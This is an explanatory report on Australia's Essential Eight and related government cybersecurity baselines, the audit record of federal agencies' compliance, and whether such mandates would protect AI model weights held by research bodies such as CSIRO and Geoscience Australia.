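# Mandated cybersecurity baselines for government research agencies in Australia, Japan and South Korea, and whether they could protect AI model weights

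## What is a mandated security baseline, and why would it matter for AI models?

A security baseline is a minimum set of security measures that every organisation in a group must have, regardless of its own risk assessment. Many governments impose one on their ministries and agencies to keep intruders out of government computer systems. In Australia, Japan and South Korea, the baseline covers at least some state research agencies. These agencies may come to hold advanced AI models that other states would like to copy.

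In Australia, the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), a government policy, requires many federal bodies to adopt the Essential Eight, a list of technical measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence agency. Japan's Common Standards cover ministries, designated corporations and independent administrative agencies. These agencies are arm's-length public bodies and include the large national research institutes. In South Korea, the National Intelligence Service (NIS) sets the rules for public institutions and inspects those institutions. Australia publishes the most about how its baseline works in practice, and South Korea the least.

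### A common floor or a choice of measures

In security, a control is a single safeguard, such as a rule that staff must log in with a second proof of identity as well as a password. A baseline is a set of controls, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several meanings for the term. The one closest to government practice, listed under *control baseline*, is a predefined set that meets the protection needs of a group of organisations. Another treats the set as a starting point that each organisation then tailors. Baselines can also vary by system. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three security baselines for US federal systems, depending on whether a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact.

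The alternative to a mandated baseline is risk-based security, in which each organisation assesses what it holds, who might want it and how much harm its loss would do, then chooses its own measures. This reduces waste, since a body with a public website and no secrets does not have to spend as much on security as a weapons laboratory. But the approach depends on the organisation's own judgement. An organisation that underestimates its risk will protect itself too little, and its paperwork will still look consistent because its measures match the risk it recorded.

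In practice governments mix the two, and the difference shows when an organisation cannot or will not apply a measure. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* gives two examples. In the first, an organisation cannot install the vendor's security fixes on a low-risk Windows server. It plans to retire the server within two months, makes a named person responsible for the risk and puts strong compensating controls in place (substitute measures that give equivalent protection). The assessor lets it keep its grade. In the second, an organisation decides that a second login step for a cloud service is not worth the effort and the likely complaints from users, so it accepts the risk, and the assessor fails it. That decision might have been legitimate, though poor, under a purely risk-based regime, but a baseline does not leave it to the organisation.

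Australia may be loosening its baseline. The Australian Signals Directorate launched *ASD Essentials* in October 2026 as an evolution of the Essential Eight, and says the new guidance lets organisations strengthen their security in line with their own risk profiles. Existing obligations stand until regulators announce changes. How far the new series loosens the minimum requirements will depend on what regulators make compulsory.

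A baseline has to suit every organisation it covers, so it tends to start from the attacks that all of them face. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the lowest passing grade of the Essential Eight for attackers who want "any victim rather than a specific victim", and the higher grades assume more skill and more deliberate targeting. An agency with something unusually valuable can go further than the baseline requires. But an agency that aims only to meet the baseline may end up well defended against ordinary intruders and poorly defended against one who wants a particular file.

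### Why governments impose one

Government bodies share networks, so one agency's weak point can be a way into another. Australia's Department of Parliamentary Services runs a network for 4,817 users, including parliamentarians, their staff and other parliamentary departments, according to IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*. The network's security depends on how well the department maintains its servers and how carefully staff in the other departments handle suspicious email.

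Sharing also weakens the incentive to spend on security. An agency that fixes an old system pays the full cost, while part of the benefit goes to everyone connected to it. Digital Forensics Magazine (2026) describes this as a collective-action problem in British government, where the risk to the whole system is high but no single organisation has reason to pay the full cost of reducing it. Ordinary budget pressure has the same effect. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies for Parliament, examined the Treasury, the National Archives and Geoscience Australia, a scientific agency. ANAO's *Cyber Resilience* reports that all three directed their security spending at short-term operational needs rather than long-term goals. Geoscience Australia had also let a tradition of scientific independence override security, a habit that other research bodies may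 well share.

An agency may also know too little to choose its own protections. It may lack the expertise to assess cyber risks, as ANAO's *Cyber Security* notes, and even a capable agency sees mainly the attacks on its own systems. An intelligence service sees attacks across the whole government and learns some things about foreign hackers that it cannot share. A mandatory list lets it pass on its conclusions without revealing the secret evidence behind them.

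The UK government recently followed similar reasoning. Its *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, rates the cyber risk to government as "critically high" and responds with mandatory requirements, central support and a new Government Cyber Unit backed by more than £210 million. The plan aims partly to strengthen central action on severe problems that departments could not resolve alone, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government to spend £210m on public sector cyber resilience* (2026).

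The money and central support matter because an order alone doesn't give an agency the staff or skills to carry it out. An agency short of both can still write policies that make it appear compliant. The Australian National Audit Office found that several Australian bodies had relied on written policies and procedures to comply, without putting the required measures in place. Whether a baseline protects anything therefore depends a great deal on how someone checks that agencies have implemented it.

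### Four ways of checking

The cheapest way to check compliance is for each agency to grade itself against the baseline and send the result to whoever runs the policy. Australian bodies under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) have had to do this every year since 2013. The method covers every agency, but the person filling in the form usually works for the agency being graded, which a poor result would make look bad. The Australian government planned a pilot to verify agencies' reports for 2024–25, to counter what an official report called "optimism bias", according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*.

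In a document review, an outsider asks for the evidence behind an agency's grade, such as policies, project plans, meeting records and printouts of system settings. This catches unsupported claims. When the ANAO reviewed 18 agencies, five had rated themselves at the required level, but only one of them had appropriate evidence for it, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. A document review is much worse at catching a measure that is documented but does not work.

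Testing the controls means going to the machines. The Australian Signals Directorate grades evidence in a way that shows why this matters:

- A written policy or a spoken assurance is "poor" evidence.
- A screenshot or report of a system's settings is "fair".
- Reading the settings on the system itself is "good".
- Trying the control out is "excellent". To check a rule that blocks unapproved programs, for instance, the assessor attempts to run a test program and sees what happens.

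The agency also tells assessors that interviews, reports and screenshots are always inferior to scripts and tools, partly because a tool can check many machines while a screenshot shows only one.

An audit published by the ANAO in 2021 shows how an agency's systems can differ from its written policies. The Future Fund, which invests money for the Australian government, had policies that barred administrators' accounts from the internet. ANAO testers found that those accounts could reach it anyway, which a review of the policy documents alone would have missed. A recent update had disrupted the settings, and the Future Fund corrected them during the audit.

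In a simulated attack, a team of friendly hackers gets a goal, such as copying a particular file without anyone noticing, and pursues it by any route the rules of the exercise allow, instead of working through a checklist of controls. The team might trick an employee or come in through a supplier, and a test of the listed controls might miss both routes. This is a bigger undertaking than the Australian Signals Directorate's "excellent" evidence, which involves one simulated action against one control. But a friendly team works to a deadline and within the law, so its failure to get in is only limited evidence that a foreign intelligence service with years to spend would also fail.

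An agency's own report can differ from what a test of its controls finds. The Attorney-General's Department, which ran the PSPF at the time, graded itself "Full" for patching operating systems in 2018–19. That grade required it, among other things, to patch the most dangerous flaws within 48 hours of the vendor's release and to confirm the fixes automatically. ANAO auditors then examined a sample of its machines. The workstations passed, but some server patches had missed the official deadlines because the department's business units had not all agreed on when to take the servers offline. Nobody had assessed the risk of leaving those flaws open. The department had also decided against running its scanning tool across all its systems, so it could have missed other gaps. The auditors lowered the grade to "Substantial".

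This was a modest failure, since the department did have a patching process and the same audit confirmed its claim to have restricted administrators' privileges properly. But an intruder may need only one unpatched server. Agencies' self-reports also vary in accuracy. In the 2018 audit, the ANAO found that Geoscience Australia had reported its own shortcomings accurately, while the National Archives had wrongly claimed to comply on two measures. Readers can't tell an accurate report from an optimistic one until somebody tests the systems.

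### What model weights are, and what a thief gets

An AI model like those behind chatbots is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training usually starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text or other data, until the model predicts well. To run the model, a computer turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result into a prediction of what comes next.

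The weights are the product of all the money spent on training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and the research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) for the models of the time. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Prices have changed since 2024, but what matters is that running a stolen model costs far less than making one.

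A stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, because the same weights in the same architecture give the same model. A company that offers a model over the internet can monitor how people use it, refuse certain requests and close accounts, and it does much of this with systems that surround the model. A thief can run the copy on other computers without those systems, so the owner loses that control. The owner also still has its own file, so it won't be alerted to the theft by a missing one.

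The owner of stolen weights also cannot undo the theft. An organisation can make stolen passwords and access keys useless by changing or cancelling them, but stolen weights keep working wherever they are, and whoever has them can make more copies or post them online. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. A stolen model becomes a little less valuable as newer ones appear, but recovery, which is a large part of ordinary cybersecurity, hardly helps. Daily backups, one of the Essential Eight, can restore an agency's files after a criminal encrypts them for ransom, but they cannot remove a copy of the weights that someone else holds.

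Only secret weights raise this problem because, as RAND points out, guarding particular copies has no value once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts secret weights with the know-how behind AI, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. Weights are a distinct digital object that an organisation can keep on a few secured servers, which helps the defender. The largest run to terabytes, so they are hard to move out unnoticed. RAND's scale of five security levels sets out how much protection weights need against different classes of attacker.

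State research institutes may come to hold weights worth that trouble because some run the public supercomputers on which a country can train its own models. A government may also ask an institute to test a company's unreleased model, or to build a model for sensitive science that the government would not publish. Other states would have a motive to steal these weights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* describes cyber operations as a central feature of the contest between nations for influence, technological advantage and economic security.

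## What does Australia's Essential Eight require, and whom does it bind?

The Essential Eight covers an organisation's internet-connected network. Most of its measures are meant to keep intruders out or limit what they can do inside, and one helps the organisation recover afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) sets out what each measure requires at Levels 1, 2 and 3. An organisation that misses Level 1 is at Level 0. The Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) requires the federal bodies it binds to reach Level 2. These bodies include several research agencies but not CSIRO, the national science agency.

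### What each measure blocks

A typical break-in might begin when an employee opens a document attached to an email. A program hidden in the document installs the attacker's software, which uses an unfixed flaw to take control of the computer. The attacker finds an administrator's password, uses it to reach other machines, and copies their files or encrypts them for ransom. Each of the eight measures hinders at least one of these steps.

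The Essential Eight restricts Microsoft Office macros, small programs inside documents that automate tasks such as formatting a report, because attackers use them to install malicious software. At Level 1, an agency must disable macros for everyone without a demonstrated business need, block them in files from the internet, scan them for viruses and stop users from changing these settings. At Level 2, it must also prevent macros from calling Windows functions directly. At Level 3, a macro may run only if it runs in a sandbox (a sealed-off area), is stored in a protected folder or has the digital signature of a publisher the agency trusts. Someone must check the macro for malicious code before it enters the folder or is signed.

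User application hardening means switching off features of everyday programs that attackers tend to abuse. At Level 1, an agency must remove or disable Internet Explorer 11, an obsolete browser, and stop other browsers from running Java or loading advertisements from the internet. At Level 2, it must also follow both ASD's and the vendor's advice on secure settings, choosing the stricter where they conflict. It must stop Office and PDF software from launching other programs, and log the commands run in PowerShell, a Windows administration tool that intruders like to use because it is already on the machine. At Level 3, it must also remove an old version of PowerShell and restrict what the current one can do.

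If malicious software still reaches a computer, application control should stop it from running. The agency approves a list of programs and blocks everything else. At Level 1, this applies to workstations, in the folders where downloads and temporary files usually land. Level 2 extends it to all folders and to internet-facing servers, and the agency also blocks legitimate programs that Microsoft has listed as open to misuse. Level 3 adds internal servers and drivers, the low-level software that runs hardware. Research agencies will probably find this harder than ordinary offices do, because scientists write and run new programs every day, often from the folders that Level 1 covers.

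Two measures concern patches, the fixes that vendors release for flaws in their software. One covers applications and the other covers operating systems. Attackers can study a new patch to find the flaw it fixes, so an agency has to install the patch before they exploit that flaw. The deadline depends on how exposed the software is and whether the flaw is urgent, meaning that the vendor rates it as critical or that a working exploit exists.

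| Software with the flaw | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise two weeks | Same | Same |
| Operating systems of internet-facing servers and network devices | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise two weeks | Same | Same |
| Office software, browsers, email and PDF programs, security products | Two weeks | Two weeks | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise two weeks |
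| Other applications | No deadline | One month | One month |
| Operating systems of workstations, internal servers and internal network devices | One month | One month | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise one month |
| Drivers and firmware (software built into hardware) | No deadline | No deadline | 48 hours if urgent, otherwise one month |

The Level 2 deadlines for patching operating systems are the same as those at Level 1. An agency at Level 2, the mandatory level, can therefore leave a critical flaw in an internal server unpatched for a month and still comply, even if attackers are already exploiting that flaw elsewhere. To find missing patches, even an agency at Level 1 must search its network for machines at least every fortnight and scan its internet-facing systems every day. It must also replace operating systems that vendors no longer support, and at Level 3 it may run only the latest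 release or the one before.

Multi-factor authentication stops an attacker who has only a password. Users must log in with both something they know and something they have, such as a phone, or with a device they unlock by PIN or fingerprint. Level 1 requires this for online services that hold the agency's sensitive data, including services that other companies run. Level 2 also requires it for logging in to the agency's own systems, and the method must resist phishing. Six-digit codes from an app don't qualify, because a fake login page can capture a code and pass it to the real site within seconds. A physical security key meets the requirement because it ties its response to the genuine site's address, which makes the response useless to a fake site. Level 3 also requires a phishing-resistant login for data repositories, such as databases and shared file stores.

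Administrators can install software, read other people's files and turn off security tools, so attackers look for their accounts. At Level 1 someone must validate each request for administrator access. Administrators need a separate account for administrative work and generally cannot use it for email or the web. At Level 2 their access lapses after 12 months unless someone renews it, or after 45 days without use. They must also connect through a jump server, an intermediate machine, so that the agency has one route to guard. At Level 3 they use specially secured workstations and get extra rights only for as long as a task requires.

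Backups help an agency recover when the other measures have failed. The agency decides how often to make them based on how much it needs the data, and must practise restoring them. An attacker who plans to demand a ransom will try to destroy the backups first, so each level stops more people from deleting them. Level 1 restricts ordinary users, and Level 2 adds most administrators. At Level 3, even backup administrators cannot alter or delete a backup during its retention period.

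From Level 2, several measures also require central logs of events such as logins, blocked programs and administrators' actions. The agency must protect the logs from tampering, analyse those from internet-facing servers promptly and report incidents to ASD. It does not have to analyse logs from internal servers and workstations until Level 3, so an intruder who gets past a Level 2 agency's internet-facing servers may reach machines that the agency is not required to monitor.

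Much of the Essential Eight assumes an office that runs Microsoft software. Supercomputers generally run Linux, where there are no Office macros to restrict, and an assessor can mark such controls "not applicable". The rules on patching, logins and administrators' accounts still make sense there. But an agency's grade may reflect the security of its office network more than that of the computers its scientists use.

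### The attacker behind each level

ASD designed each level's requirements around a certain kind of attacker. The Level 1 attacker uses widely available tools against many organisations, looking for any easy victim. Such an attacker might search for servers with a known flaw or try passwords stolen from another website.

Attackers at Level 2 spend more time on a target and on making their tools work. They send more effective phishing messages and know how to get around weak multi-factor authentication, which is a good reason to require phishing-resistant authentication at this level. But they still limit the time and money they spend on any one victim.

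At Level 3, attackers rely much less on public tools and study how a particular organisation defends itself. They may trick an employee into helping them bypass a control. They may also get around strong multi-factor authentication by stealing the token a system issues after login and using it to pose as the user. Once inside, they look for administrators' passwords, move to other parts of the network and cover their tracks. They also exploit old software, poor logging and newly published flaws. Several Level 3 requirements directly address these methods, such as the 48-hour deadline for internal machines and the analysis of logs from every server and workstation.

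The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to decide which methods they want to stop, rather than which groups, because a group capable of advanced methods may use basic ones on some targets. The levels therefore do not correspond neatly to criminals and spies. A foreign intelligence service might well try a leaked password first, and Level 1 would help against that.

ASD says that Level 3, the highest level, will not stop attackers who are "willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort" to get into a target. A state that wants a particular agency's files could easily fit that description. ASD tells organisations to consider the rest of its advice, including the *Information Security Manual*, a much longer catalogue of controls. An agency that expects such an attacker therefore has to work out for itself what more it needs.

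### How an agency gets its grade

An agency's overall level is that of its weakest measure. Suppose an agency meets Level 3 on seven measures, but its staff log in with codes from a phone app. A phishing page can capture those codes, so the agency reaches only Level 1 for multi-factor authentication and therefore overall. It fails the PSPF requirement, which an agency at only Level 2 on all eight measures would meet.

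Within each measure, too, one ineffective control is enough to stop an organisation from claiming a level, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. At the Future Fund, auditors found that administrators' accounts could reach the internet despite a policy against it. Under the current model, that fault alone could put an agency at Level 0, because blocking such access is a Level 1 control.

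This strictness makes sense if attackers look for the easiest way in. ASD designed the measures to complement each other, and tells organisations to reach the same level on all eight before they aim higher. But the overall grade doesn't show how an agency is doing on each measure. An agency with one outdated login method and an agency that has barely started could both be at Level 1. An agency can also spend a year improving seven measures without changing its grade.

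Assessors can accept compensating controls, which are equivalent substitutes for the required ones. This makes the system less rigid, and research agencies are likely to need that flexibility. For example, a laboratory instrument may depend on a computer whose operating system the vendor stopped supporting years ago. Even Level 1 of the model requires replacing that operating system, but a new one might not work with the instrument. The agency might instead disconnect the computer from the network, control how staff move data off it, and ask the assessor to accept these measures as equivalent.

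To get an exception, an agency must document why it needs one, how long the substitute will last, and how risky the system was before and after. Someone with the proper authority must accept the remaining risk, and no approval can last more than a year. Managers cannot use the process to skip a whole measure simply by accepting the risk.

Whether a substitute control is equivalent is still a matter of judgement, and two assessors could disagree about the same laboratory computer. ASD does not require an independent assessor, though a government policy, regulator or contract may. If an agency assesses itself, its own staff may decide whether its substitutes are good enough.

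### From four measures to eight

iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* dates ASD's earlier list, the Top Four, to 2012. The list consisted of application control, the two patching measures and limits on administrators' privileges, and the government made it mandatory in April 2013. ASD published the full eight in February 2017 and the maturity model that June, but the government did not require the additional four at first. One amendment to the PSPF, described in a notice on the Department of Home Affairs site, kept the Top Four mandatory and required agencies only to consider the rest of ASD's strategies.

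Level 2 on all eight strategies became mandatory on 1 July 2022, according to Orro (2026), an IT company. These bodies must also consider whether the threats they face justify Level 3. A research agency with unusually valuable data might conclude that they do, but the policy leaves that decision to the agency.

Meanwhile, ASD kept raising the standard for each level. Agencies that patched within two weeks once qualified for Level 2. After a 2021 revision, even Level 1 required patching internet-facing services within two weeks, or within 48 hours if an exploit existed, according to iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight*. In November 2023, ASD began requiring phishing-resistant authentication at a lower level than before and told organisations to follow the stricter of its own and vendors' guidance on secure settings, according to the security vendor Cybernion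 (2026).

An agency could therefore drop a level without any change in its defences. Chris Horlyck, who heads cyber security resilience at ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to iTnews that this had happened. ASD had been adding its responses to new attack methods to the existing levels because the model had nowhere else to put them. Level 2 grades from 2022 and 2024 are not equivalent, and the share of federal bodies at Level 2 fell after the 2023 changes, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

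### What the ASD Essentials change

Shifting grades were one reason for replacing the Essential Eight. Another was that ASD designed it for computers on an organisation's own premises, before most organisations used cloud services. Cloud providers and their customers share responsibility for security, and Horlyck said the old controls do not fit that arrangement well.

The ASD Essentials, launched on 15 October 2026, have separate chapters for different kinds of technology. The first three cover enterprise IT (the office networks and servers that the Essential Eight was written for), operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment) and services delivered entirely through the cloud. The Australian Signals Directorate also publishes a guide to considering AI within the series. There is no AI chapter yet, but Horlyck said in June that there might be one on AI agents, because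 software that acts on a network by itself raises distinct questions about identity and access.

Each chapter has principles, actions and domains. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes principles as the results an organisation should achieve and actions as the work needed to achieve them. ASD has matched many of the actions to known attack techniques. Domains are groups of assets and business functions with similar risks, and each domain gets its own rating.

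The enterprise chapter replaces the eight measures and their maturity levels with eight domains, according to Epic IT, an IT services company. Priority phases show an organisation what to do first. An assessor rates each action "not effective", "partially effective" or "fully effective", or marks it as not yet assessed. Organisations will report their security area by area, according to iTnews' *ASD's Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*.

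Separate ratings would keep one bad measure from hiding seven good ones, as happens with a single grade. They might also suit research agencies, which could concentrate on the systems that hold their most valuable work. Horlyck said the series puts more emphasis on protecting an organisation's "crown jewels" and less on a thin layer of defence around the whole network.

But area-by-area ratings make a mandate harder to write. "Level 2 on all eight" is a clear threshold, even if assessors disagree about how some agencies meet it. The Essentials have no obvious equivalent, so the government will have to decide which actions are compulsory, how effective they must be and whether an agency can fail one domain and still comply. If it requires too little, agencies could indefinitely present partial ratings as progress.

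It is also hard to find people who can judge whether an agency has achieved a result, which takes more skill than checking that it has installed a prescribed control. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, warned that the new guidance "would only be as good as the people carrying it out", according to Information Age, the society's magazine. The government's register has more than 400 security assessors, who work mainly for government and large companies, so federal agencies are better placed than small businesses to find one. Assessors may still find the new method more demanding.

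None of this has replaced the existing mandate. In June 2026 Horlyck expected the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about 12 months (roughly mid-2027) and to retire it in 24 (roughly mid-2028). ASD is keeping both frameworks on its website during the transition. According to Epic IT, there is no mandatory changeover date yet.

### Which research agencies have to comply

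The PSPF is much wider than the Essential Eight, covering governance, risk, information, technology, personnel and physical security. The Department of Home Affairs reissues it every year, and issued the current version on 1 July 2026 in its *PSPF Annual Release* (2026). This version added planning for post-quantum cryptography (encryption that should withstand quantum computers), training on AI use and on countering foreign interference, obligations for staff who use their own devices, and tighter limits on posting details of security clearances online. The department's announcement, *PSPF Release 2026 now available* (2026), lists no change to the Essential Eight.

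Level 2 therefore remains the requirement. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported on the department's 2026 advisory on frontier AI. In it, the department told agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to defend themselves, and again pointed them to the Essential Eight, along with the *Information Security Manual*.

According to the law firm Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), the PSPF is mandatory for non-corporate Commonwealth entities but only better practice for corporate ones. A non-corporate entity, such as a department, is legally part of the Commonwealth of Australia, while a corporate entity is a separate legal person that the government owns or controls. Australia's main research agencies include both kinds.

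| Agency | Main work | Legal form | Is Level 2 mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIRO | General science, including AI | Corporate | No |
| Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO) | Nuclear research | Corporate | No |
| Australian Institute of Marine Science | Tropical marine science | Corporate | No |
| Geoscience Australia | Geology and mapping | Non-corporate | Yes |
| Bureau of Meteorology | Weather and climate | Non-corporate | Yes |
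| Defence Science and Technology Group | Military research | Part of the Department of Defence, which is non-corporate | Yes, through the department |

This division has little to do with how sensitive the research is. The mandate covers the agency that maps Australia's geology but not the one that runs its research reactor, although separate laws govern nuclear material. It also excludes CSIRO, whose Data61 arm is one of the country's main public centres for AI research. If CSIRO trained a model that foreign governments wanted, the PSPF would not require it to protect the weights even to Level 2.

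CSIRO, ANSTO and the marine institute can still voluntarily adopt all or part of the Essential Eight and choose their own target level. The expectation of better practice may encourage them to do so, but it does not assure outsiders that any of them has chosen or reached a particular level.

An entity's legal form also affects whether it must follow urgent orders. The secretary of the Department of Home Affairs can issue directions that bind non-corporate entities. A February 2025 direction required them to remove products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and block their use, Mallesons reports. The PSPF does not make such directions binding on corporate bodies like CSIRO, which would have to decide for themselves whether to comply.

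A government that wanted the mandate to cover a sensitive model could give the model to a department. The Australian AI Safety Institute is in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, so the PSPF applies to it. The institute and its British counterpart have agreed to share insights from tests of AI systems' hacking abilities, according to Information Age. The PSPF also requires the bodies it binds to put AI systems through a formal authorisation process, whether they run the systems themselves or another organisation does.

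Contracts can extend the requirements to other organisations. A company that stores or handles federal data must apply PSPF controls if its government contract requires them, and a department could presumably include the same terms in an agreement with CSIRO. Those terms would cover a model the department gave CSIRO for testing, but not one CSIRO built with its own funds, unless CSIRO chose to apply the same protection.

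## How well have Australian agencies complied?

Most of the Australian agencies that auditors have examined fell short of the mandatory measures. Agencies' own reports are more favourable, but even these put only 22 per cent of federal bodies at Level 2 of the Essential Eight in June 2025, three years after the government made that level compulsory for many of them.

### What the auditors found

The government made the Top Four, the forerunner of the Essential Eight, mandatory in 2013. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published its first cybersecurity audit in June 2014. ANAO's audits up to 2021 measured agencies against the Top Four. Its 2026 audit used the current requirement, Level 2 on all eight measures.

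| Audit published | Bodies examined | Requirement | Bodies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 7 | Top Four | 0 |
| May 2016 | 4 | Top Four | 2 |
| March 2017 | 3, all from the 2014 audit | Top Four | 1 |
| 2018 | 3 | Top Four | 1 |
| 2021 | 7 | Top Four | 0 |
| June 2026 | 1 | Essential Eight at Level 2 | 0 |

The tax office, the customs service and the Department of Human Services were among the agencies that failed in 2014. All three assured a parliamentary committee that they would comply during 2016. Auditors later found that only Human Services had done so. The tax office and the immigration department, which had absorbed customs, still did not comply. One of them expected to finish by November 2017, and the other could not give a date.

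At the start of the 2016 audit, all four agencies told the auditors that they complied. The Department of Agriculture and AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, did comply, but the federal police and the Department of Industry did not.

By the middle of 2018 ANAO had examined 14 different bodies and found that four (29 per cent) complied. By contrast, 60 per cent of the bodies under the mandate reported having the Top Four in place in 2016–17, up from 48 per cent two years earlier. The audited and self-reported rates aren't directly comparable, because ANAO does not choose agencies at random. It picked the 2018 group for the character and sensitivity of those agencies' information. Still, the auditors found false claims of compliance in both 2016 and 2018, so the choice of agencies is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

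The 2021 audit produced fewer surprises. Of the seven agencies that the Australian National Audit Office examined, four had reported that they had not fully implemented any of the Top Four. The other three had reported fully implementing at least one measure, but two of them were each wrong about one. The Attorney-General's Department had missed some server patches, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not properly documented that its administrators needed their access. Six of the seven agencies had reported some shortfall, and three of those six had set no date for reaching the required grade.

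ANAO left some technical detail out of the 2021 report after the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) warned that attackers use public information about weaknesses to target their attacks. As a result, outsiders know more about one science agency's defences in 2018 than they are likely to learn about any agency audited since.

### Geoscience Australia

Geoscience Australia met none of the four mandatory cybersecurity measures when the Australian National Audit Office examined its systems in late 2017 and early 2018. The audit also covered the Treasury and the National Archives. Geoscience Australia produces maps and geological surveys, helps to provide tsunami warnings, and monitors earthquakes, bushfires and nuclear tests.

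The agency had no application control, but it had some substitute measures that stopped staff from installing unapproved programs on their desktops. The auditors considered these measures barely adequate for ordinary users and inadequate for administrators, who could still install what they liked.

Geoscience Australia installed some security patches every month and others not at all. The rule at the time required agencies to install critical patches within 48 hours, but Geoscience Australia took 7 to 30 days to install most of them. DXC Technology, the contractor that ran the agency's computers, had agreed to the 48-hour limit in its contract. But the agency had no procedure for checking that patches had been installed, so it could not easily hold DXC to the deadline.

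The agency did better in some respects at managing administrators' accounts. It had sound written rules, and it granted and withdrew privileges properly. But it had little visibility of who had access to its non-Windows application servers or what they did with that access. Its controls on access to databases and operating systems were also weak. The lack of visibility on non-Windows servers is worrying for a research body because a lot of scientific computing runs on Linux.

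The auditors rated the agency "vulnerable", the worst of their four categories, meaning it was exposed to both outside attackers and misuse by insiders. They rated the Treasury "cyber resilient", the best category. The National Archives was in between, with reasonable protection against insiders but not against outsiders.

Geoscience Australia did better than the Treasury and the Archives in one area, testing backups. All three made daily backups, but only Geoscience Australia regularly restored its backups to a test system, which it did once a month. The other two relied on staff requests for lost files to find out whether their backups worked.

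The auditors blamed much of the failure on culture. Geoscience Australia prioritised letting its scientists run whatever applications their work needed, and gave little thought to the effect on security. It had also spent too little on security for several years, which the auditors attributed to its limited understanding of its own importance in national disasters.

ASD had assessed the agency's security in July 2016 and told its leaders that it did not comply with the mandatory measures. The chief executive accepted the risks, and the agency did no further assessment and planned no improvements until 2017. A mandatory baseline is supposed to prevent this decision, but the chief executive faced no obvious penalty for making it. The agency reported its non-compliance in 2017, as the rules required. At that time, the government did not publish agencies' reports, and ASD did not use them to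 decide where to follow up.

By the end of the audit, Geoscience Australia's new leadership team had set up a security working group, hired a senior consultant and drawn up a plan to meet the Top Four by late 2018. The audit is now eight years old, so it is poor evidence of how secure the agency is today, but other research bodies are likely to face the same conflict between application control and the way scientists work.

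The National Archives reported full compliance in July 2017, but the auditors found that it failed two of the four measures. The first was application control, which it had put on desktops but not on servers. The Archives explained that it had read the rules literally, and they referred to "standard operating environments", which its servers did not have. The second was operating system patching. It had installed fewer than 20 per cent of critical patches on its servers within 48 hours, and some servers ran operating systems that their vendors no longer supported.

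Neither the Archives nor the Treasury could show the auditors evidence for its self-assessment. The Treasury turned out to comply anyway, so an agency can still have the required controls in place when it lacks evidence of them.

### Other bodies with valuable data

ANAO has also examined agencies that are not research institutes but hold data that outsiders might want. IP Australia, which handles patents, was among the seven failures in 2014 and among the seven in 2021. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also failed in 2014. In May 2026 ANAO reported on the bureau's preparations for that August's census and found that it had given "insufficient consideration to holistic planning for cybersecurity", according to Information Age's *Parliament House fails key cyber benchmarks*. The bureau had identified some vulnerabilities late, and the auditors urged it to deal with those that remained.

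The Reserve Bank and ASC, the government-owned company formerly called the Australian Submarine Corporation, did better, although the mandate did not cover them. Both made the Essential Eight compulsory in their own security rules. Where they could not use a prescribed control, they assessed the risk and designed a substitute, and ANAO found that the substitutes worked. This shows that voluntary adoption, the only route for CSIRO and ANSTO, can work. However, a central bank has unusually strong reasons to invest in security, and probably more money for it than most laboratories.

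### The Department of Parliamentary Services

The Department of Parliamentary Services relied on substitutes that didn't work, according to the Australian National Audit Office's June 2026 report, *Management of cyber security in the Department of Parliamentary Services*. The auditors found that the department had implemented seven of the eight measures below the required standard, seven years after hackers working for a foreign state broke into the network it runs. They rated its baseline of controls "partly effective".

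The department relied on compensating controls that did not cover all of its systems, and it did not properly manage the vulnerabilities it had already found. IDM reports that it also lacked a complete list of its key systems and had approved new systems whose risks exceeded its own limits. The working group meant to coordinate security did not meet in the 12 months the auditors examined.

This was partly a staffing problem. The department had lost many of its IT staff over the previous 18 months, according to Cyber Daily's *Australia’s Department of Parliamentary Services has only ‘partly effective’ cyber security stature* (2026). Its users also made its job harder, because members of parliament are not its employees and expect to work in their own way. After the 2019 attack, the department told an inquiry that it had all of the Top Four in place but not all of the Essential Eight because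 of its "unique" need to offer parliamentarians flexibility, according to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*. In 2026 the auditors again found that it had limited ability to apply controls to some of the people it served. Geoscience Australia had a similar difficulty with its scientists.

The department accepted the findings. It had begun a review of its security governance in December 2025, and the 2026–27 Budget included money for a project to secure the network.

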